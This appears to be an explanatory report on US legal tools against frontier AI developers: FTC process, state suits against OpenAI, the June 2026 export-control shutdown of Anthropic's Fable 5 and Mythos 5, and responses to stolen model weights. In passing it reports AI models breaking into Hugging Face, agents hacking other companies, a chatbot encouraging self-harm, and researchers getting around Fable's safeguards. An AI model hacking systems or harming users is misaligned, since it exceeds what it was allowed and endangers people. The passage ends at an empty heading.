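The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an unnamed person's account that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The same person said the FTC also plans to make executives testify.

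If the FTC's staff conclude that a company broke the law, the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, which restricts what they can do in future. The FTC takes public comments on the proposed order for 30 days before making it final. If a company fights the complaint inside the agency, it normally gets a hearing about eight months later, and the decision can then be appealed to the commissioners and a federal court.

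The process has no standard length, but even an urgent case can take more than a year. In March 2018, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of users. It announced a settlement 16 months later. Some investigations never produce a public result. The FTC sent OpenAI a demand for information in 2023, but no public complaint appears to have followed.

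Facebook paid $5 billion because the FTC accused it of violating an earlier consent order. A company usually faces no civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, but each violation of an order can cost it more than $50,000. The first case against a developer might therefore matter mostly for the rules it imposed on the developer's later conduct.

### The quicker route, and its limits

Section 13(b) lets the FTC go straight to federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law the agency enforces. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and weighs the public interest against the harm to the company. In fraud cases, judges have granted temporary restraining orders within days, sometimes before the defendant knew about the case.

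A developer that had already switched off its model might escape an injunction. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FTC can't use Section 13(b) merely because a company broke the law in the past. The FTC would have to show that the developer was about to break the law again, perhaps by restarting the model without fixing it.

For decades the FTC also used Section 13(b) to recover money for consumers, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section authorises injunctions but not restitution. The FTC can still seek money under another section, usually after a longer process inside the agency or when a company has broken a specific rule. *AMG* did not weaken the FTC's power to stop a product, which matters most in an emergency.

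The FTC has used this power to halt businesses that attracted customers with claims about AI. In September 2024, for instance, a court temporarily shut down Ascend Ecom, which the FTC accused of falsely promising that its AI tools would earn customers an income from online shops. The FTC doesn't appear to have used the power to halt a frontier model.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is probably the closest example of the agency stopping an AI system. The FTC said Rite Aid's facial recognition software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In December 2023, Rite Aid settled the case by agreeing not to use such software for surveillance for five years. But it had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban only kept it from resuming.

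### What the current Commission wants to pursue

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has been more willing to pursue companies for false claims about AI than for making tools that other people might misuse. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against a case over Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews, but the FTC obtained a consent order. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency was to review past investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, it reopened the Rytr case and set the order aside.

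Over the same period, the FTC kept bringing deception cases. For example, it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when the tool was right about half the time on ordinary text. Most FTC investigations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many others the review ended.

Under this approach, the FTC might not act against a developer whose model helped a user commit a crime. It would have a better case if the developer had exaggerated its safeguards. The 2026 investigation may mark a shift, since it covers incidents in which the models themselves caused the damage. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he may now hear of an incident much sooner than an FTC chair normally would.

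### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable although it had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and collected data from young children without their parents' consent. The state's claims include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida wants a permanent injunction, damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. Wilful violations include those the company should have known about.

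On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also blame the company for agents that hacked other companies. They connect this to consumer law by arguing that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests its products. Some states want courts to restrict work on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

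OpenAI replied that no system is perfect but that it had built strong protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July break-in.

| Event | What officials did | Time since the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shooting at Florida State University, 17 April 2025 | Florida announced its investigation of OpenAI, 9 April 2026 | 357 days |
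| The same shooting | Florida sued, 1 June 2026 | 410 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, 11 July 2026 | Florida asked for a temporary injunction, citing the break-in among other incidents, 28 September 2026 | 79 days |
| The same break-in | The FTC sent its demands and eight more states sued, 14 October 2026 | 95 days |

An attorney general can evidently move quickly once an incident becomes a priority. Prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman at Florida State University after the shooting. Florida sued more than a year after the shooting but only 53 days after announcing its investigation.

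A dispute over which court should hear the case then delayed it further. By July the case was in federal court, and Florida was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

In the boldest of these moves, Florida has asked a county circuit court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by publicly calling for a slowdown (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI could object that a state consumer law doesn't reach research in California on models that no Floridian has used.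 The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

### Can the threat of a lawsuit prevent harm?

Consumer law allows officials to act before anybody has been hurt, although critics of relying on it argue otherwise. A practice can be unfair if it is only likely to cause injury, and Section 13(b) covers a company that is about to break the law. But officials need evidence to act early, and developers hold most of it and generally don't have to report a worrying test result.

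Supporters reply that companies behave better when they expect to be sued. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida's suit. A year earlier, Meta and OpenAI had announced limits on conversations about suicide the week before the FTC issued its companion chatbot orders, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*. The timing fits the argument, but OpenAI was also facing private lawsuits and bad publicity, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Changes made under pressure also don't always work. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new teen protections didn't work as intended.

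Large settlements make the threat of legal action more credible. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, settling claims by nearly every state. The settlement came almost three years after 42 attorneys general sued the company. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, presumably because it didn't want to be the only company bearing the cost.

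Liability probably deters best when harms are frequent and traceable to a product, as with a chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice. It deters rare catastrophes less, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and its managers may doubt that the catastrophe will ever happen. Under deception law, a developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less, without making its models safer.

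The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage developers from reporting incidents. Florida and the other states are already using OpenAI's self-disclosed breaches as evidence against the company.

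## Can the US government order a model withdrawn?

No US statute clearly lets an agency order a frontier model off the market. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result by telling Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Most customers couldn't use them again until 1 July.

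The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, a notice from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) telling one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement starts immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

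### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They have the same underlying capabilities, including an exceptional ability to find flaws in software. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, which could use it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards against hacking. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

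Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

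The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

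David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, gave the government's side in a social media post the next day. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) recounts his claim that the government told Anthropic about the flaw, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, played it down and refused to fix it. Sacks said the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls.

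Officials had other worries. Albergotti's source said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. A source close to the company said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

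Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

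Some people saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk". Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and Fable remained unavailable.

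Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic would therefore find it risky to ignore its reporting commitment, although no statute imposes it.

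### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter didn't tell Anthropic to stop serving Americans.

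Blocking users outside the United States would therefore not have been enough. It would have missed a French student in Boston, who counts as foreign, and needlessly blocked an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If it had guessed, each mistake could have exposed it to the criminal and civil penalties that Lutnick threatened.

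The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted those employees from the restrictions on Mythos two weeks later.

Officials had spent part of 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable altogether, so the shutdown was an outcome they had sought. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. But the company probably could not have sorted hundreds of millions of users by nationality in one evening.

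### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but other officials also weighed in. According to Transformer, citing Politico, they included Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the BIS head Jeffrey Kessler and several White House aides. Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

Anthropic may have struggled to tell whom it had to satisfy. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reported that Cairncross was holding technical meetings too, and that he had clashed with Bessent. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked which evaluations the order was based on.

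According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. The order could therefore go out within hours, without a formal review by the department that knows most about the risk, such as Energy for nuclear risks.

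Kessler also denied that the order "was based on a phone call", saying it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for that work. His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that CAISI was peripheral to the decision.

CAISI's later work didn't obviously support the order either. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of their view, and CAISI could no longer publish its own assessments. Even if CAISI did find the safeguards strong, it might still have considered the underlying model too dangerous.

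### Was the order lawful?

A Canadian nurse working in Ohio on a temporary visa might ask Fable to summarise an article. The Commerce Department can require a licence for this only if it has a power to impose controls, its reason fits that power, and an export takes place.

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the authority, which lets the department set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe section 4817 requires. Kessler testified that is-informed letters need no such review, but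 this doesn't settle the question because section 4817 may have its own requirements.

Lutnick also cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. This section allows BIS to send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that fear, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this section to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, including people with no obvious link to those services.

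The department's hardest task is to show that the nurse's request involves an export, since she and Anthropic's servers may both be in the United States. The regulations cover people like her with a "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who shows a Chinese colleague in California the plans for a controlled machine may need a licence, even though the plans never leave the building.

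When the nurse sends Fable a question, she gets an answer but sees nothing like those plans, such as the model's weights, code or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS took a narrow view of "release" in 2016, when it said theoretical or potential access to technology isn't enough. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that answering a prompt releases the model's technology.

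The department doesn't need the deemed export rule to restrict access by users abroad, but it has a similar problem. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. That suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although a court might give little weight to a bill that hasn't become law.

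The regulations' treatment of ordinary software also counts against the order. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is very hard for people to follow. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not. That holds even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from the object code, which Fable's users don't even get.

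Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already made widely available. But the argument about release depends on people using Fable without ever receiving the software, and if that is true, Anthropic would have trouble showing that it had published it.

### The best case for the order

The order's defenders can reply that a foreign government can copy much of what a model can do without its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have done this to its models. If access lets a rival rebuild a capability, a rule that covers only files will miss the main way the capability leaves the country.

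This is a serious argument for export controls on hosted models, but it would justify a narrower order. Distillation requires asking a model many questions, so the department could have required limits on bulk use, or checks on new and suspicious accounts, without ending the nurse's access.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, suggests another theory. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreigner information needed to build such software, the answer itself could be the export. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user clearly receives the answer.

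Nearly all of Fable's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the government would also have to justify banning the harmless ones. Rozenshtein thinks it could do so only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. If officials sincerely believed this on 12 June, waiting for someone to extract a dangerous answer would have defeated the purpose of a precaution.

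On 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible but didn't say that the order was lawful. The letter turned out to fit his theory poorly. According to the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick imposed controls on the models, not on particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers might help someone build.

| What counts as the export | Whose access it could restrict | Main difficulty |
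| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can reach the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who could get those answers | Lutnick's letter named no such answers |
| Any use of the hosted model | All foreign users | BIS has long treated remote use as outside export controls |

Lutnick needed the broadest of these theories, which is also the legally weakest. The government might still have won in court, because judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it could also raise free speech problems, because courts have treated published computer code as speech.

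### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, did. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company had built its product on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

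Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued in a lawsuit that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of "arbitrary disruption".

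*Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a decision on whether the order was legal. The next dispute could easily end the same way. A developer that loses its main product has strong reasons to settle within weeks, and once the government restores access, the developer's customers have little left to sue about. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked an appeals court to reconsider a ruling against it in that case.

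### The order as an emergency measure

The government acted fast. It heard from Jassy on a Thursday, and both models were offline by Friday night, less than five hours after the letter arrived. By contrast, the FTC took months to make its first known demand after the Hugging Face break-in. If the danger had been as grave as Sacks believed, the speed of the order might have prevented a lot of harm.

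The order was much less precise. Officials said they feared foreign military intelligence services, but the order cut off American hospitals and banks too, and it did not cover other companies' models. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, while Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could produce everything in Amazon's report. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic was describing what testers had got out of Fable, and the government may have been thinking of what someone could do with it if the rest of the safeguards failed.

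Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, because the government hasn't published its evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Officials may have had classified evidence that none of these people had seen, such as intelligence about Chinese access. But Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the flaw, and a developer can't fix a flaw quickly without an explanation of it.

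Anthropic eventually trained a new filter to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which could slow down people who use Fable to fix flaws. The government can fairly say that its pressure produced a fix. Whether the fix justified going over two weeks without the models depends on how dangerous the original flaw was.

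The order cut off some people who were working on the same problem as the US government, including the UK's AISI, which was evaluating the models at the time. Allied organisations that had used Mythos to find security flaws in their own systems also had to stop. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed AI of its own. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the administration was at the same time running a programme to sell American AI systems to the same allies.

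Export controls also can't do much about a service that is only for Americans. If a developer checked every user's passport or residence permit, accepted only citizens and permanent residents, and kept its foreign staff away from the model, it wouldn't be exporting anything, even on Lutnick's reading of the law. BIS would then have no licence to refuse, though the model could still help an American criminal attack a hospital. A letter would be just as weak against a developer whose American staff were testing a model in-house, as OpenAI was doing when its models broke into Hugging Face. But few developers could set up such checks overnight, so a letter might still force a temporary shutdown.

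The order may have had more effect as a warning to other developers. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order on AI had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted. Yet Kessler told the House in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A developer that receives a request from the White House can guess that an order might follow if it refuses, even if its lawyers doubt that a court would uphold one.

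Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block dangerous models. Days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power in an essay, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would regulate models more directly than export law does. According to CyberScoop, their AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA order frontier developers to install a means of slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems, regardless of users' nationality.

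## What could the US do if model weights were stolen or leaked?

The US government could investigate the theft, prosecute anyone it managed to arrest and sanction foreign companies that received the weights. It could not get the weights back, because it could never be sure of finding every copy. Its response might also start late, since no general federal law requires a developer to report a theft.

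### Weights as an export

The Commerce Department's June order was weakest where it claimed that answering a foreigner's question exports the model. Sending the weights abroad is much easier to call an export, because the recipient then has the technology itself and can run, alter or copy it without contacting the developer again. The Harvard Law Review doubted the department's theory about hosted access, but wrote that access to weights probably does count as a release of technology.

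A transfer can still be legal, because most exports need no licence. Whether BIS requires one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS lists sensitive items and gives each type a classification number. Until January 2025, model weights had no number of their own.

### The control that BIS doesn't enforce

A week before President Biden left office, BIS (2025) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and created classification 4E091 for model weights. The classification covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the threshold would rise as developers released larger open-weight models. Companies from a short list of allied countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely.

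The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced with certain American chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. In principle, a foreign recipient of stolen weights couldn't escape the control by retraining the model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, President Trump's Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Many people, including the Harvard Law Review's contributor, have since treated the rule as gone.

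At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined whether the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded on 12 May 2026 that the rule remained in effect. The department had said on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one. It told GAO that it had only begun the process, and GAO knew of no formal steps since. The department doesn't appear to have rescinded the rule by early December.

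Exporters therefore face a licence requirement that the government has promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises them to keep checking their transactions for compliance, because the government has five years to bring a case and could reverse its policy. Officials would have little reason to be as lenient with a thief. But the thief's lawyers could point to the department's public promise, and prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation.

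Some export rules don't depend on 4E091. For example, sending almost any American technology to North Korea requires a licence, as does sending it to most organisations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations it considers a threat to US interests. BIS could also send an is-informed letter about a model's weights, but the letter would bind the developer, not a thief who never received it.

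### An insider copies the weights abroad

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco starts copying a frontier model's weights to a server in China on a Friday night, and the developer finds out on Monday. Even if the files total several terabytes, a fast connection could have transferred them before noon on Saturday.

The developer should probably call the FBI, which would open the case with the Justice Department. BIS has its own investigators, who could join if the engineer appeared to have broken export rules. Within a day or two, agents could ask a judge for warrants to search the engineer's home, devices and American online accounts. They could also arrest the engineer if they had enough evidence and the engineer was still in the country.

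The government would have several legal tools, each with a weak point:

| Tool | What officials would have to show | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge of trade-secret theft | The engineer knowingly took a secret to benefit someone else and harm its owner | The developer must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret |
| Charge of economic espionage | The engineer meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government | Intent is hard to prove |
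| Charge of computer crime | The engineer opened files that were off limits | It may fail if the engineer's job included access to the weights |
| Charge of an export violation | The engineer wilfully exported the weights without a required licence | BIS doesn't enforce 4E091 |
| Entity List | The foreign recipient threatens US security or foreign policy | It restricts future supplies, such as chips, but not the use of the weights |
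| Trade-secret sanctions | A foreigner knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft | They do little to a recipient with no American business |

The computer-crime charge is weaker against an insider who had permission to open the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing files they are allowed to open. An outside hacker would not have this defence.

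The best recent example of insider theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, though he didn't take any weights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer.

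The authorities moved quickly once Google became suspicious. According to the indictment, Google learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024. But he had begun taking files about 20 months earlier, which would have been ample time to pass on a model's weights.

The rest of the case took much longer. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit China's government, even though prosecutors had shown that he applied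 to a Shanghai government programme for recruiting talent. The judge left the trade-secret convictions in place, and each carries up to ten years in prison.

Sanctions came last, and Hess (2026) reported them in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, almost three years after former Google engineer Ding downloaded the files. MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that the State Department targeted Ding's business network and that he is appealing his conviction.

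The government had not used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law made for such thefts, until that February. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes how the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company, along with its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The network dealt in stolen American hacking tools. The Treasury sanctioned it on the same day under an older executive order (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Freezing property and blocking transactions can make stolen goods harder to sell, but may not deter a company that only wants to run a model in its own data centre.

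In the imagined case, who owned the server would matter more than where it was. If an American cloud company ran it, a US warrant could cover the data and the company could close the account. If a Chinese company ran it, the FBI would have to ask China's government for help, which could take months or never come. The US military might break in and delete the files, but nobody could know whether the recipient had already copied them.

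### The weights appear on a download site

If the developer found its weights on a public download site, the FBI and the Justice Department would again open the case, this time without a suspect. They would need to find out whether an insider, a hacker or a careless supplier was responsible. CISA could help the developer look for an intruder.

Removing the files would be more urgent than finding the culprit, and the developer would probably have to start the removal itself. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American site can generally avoid liability for its users' uploads by promptly removing material after a copyright complaint. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because a training process sets the numbers rather than a person. Most large sites would probably remove the files before that question was settled.

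No federal agency has a general power to order a site to delete weights the same day. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction against trade-secret theft, and the FBI can seek a warrant to seize a site's web address if the site is part of a crime. Someone who copied the files in good faith from a public page would be harder to pursue, and might argue that the weights were no longer a secret. A foreign site could ignore an American court, and a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent has no central copy to delete.

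In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent. Meta's copyright complaints got some links and copies removed, but the weights stayed in circulation. Within days, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Today's frontier models need far more powerful computers, so fewer people could use a leaked one, but a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group still could.

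Export law might stop applying to the weights as they began to spread. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes published software and technology, which roughly means anything that people can freely get and pass on, for example from a public website. A developer that deliberately releases an open-weight model therefore doesn't need a licence for each foreign download.

Someone in the United States who found the leaked weights online and sent them abroad could argue that they were sharing published software. The original leaker would have a weaker argument, since prosecutors could reply that a thief has no right to publish someone else's secret, or that the weights left the country before they became public. Nobody appears to have tested either reply in a case about model weights. If the exclusion for published software does cover stolen weights, a thief could end most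 export controls on them by posting them publicly.

Sanctions law has a similar limit. The Harvard Law Review points to the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the main emergency sanctions law to restrict "informational materials". The Treasury could still freeze the assets of a gang that stole the weights, but might not be able to ban people from exchanging files that were already public.

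Officials could also ask cloud companies to watch for customers running the leaked model. Even the Diffusion Rule would have helped little here, because its warning to cloud companies concerned foreign customers training controlled models, not people running stolen ones.

### Must the developer tell the federal government?

In many cases, a developer that discovers its weights have been stolen or leaked doesn't legally have to tell any federal agency. California requires developers to report a theft only after someone is hurt, whereas the EU sets a deadline for reporting serious security breaches.

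Some developers have narrower federal duties. Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. Defence contractors generally have 72 hours to report a breach of systems that hold protected military information. CIRCIA may eventually require large developers to report serious breaches of their own servers, but its reporting duties aren't yet in force.

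A breach in October 2026 shows how long it can take just to establish that weights are missing. Fireworks AI runs and customises AI models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first public notice, three days later, the company reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second intrusion on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines.

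On 9 November, Fireworks disclosed that the intruders had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and hired outside investigators. Nothing suggests that the intruders accessed a complete frontier model, and they seem mainly to have wanted to resell access to AI models. But they got in through a supplier's supplier, so a developer could lose weights even if no one breaches its own network.

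### What Trump told the agencies to do

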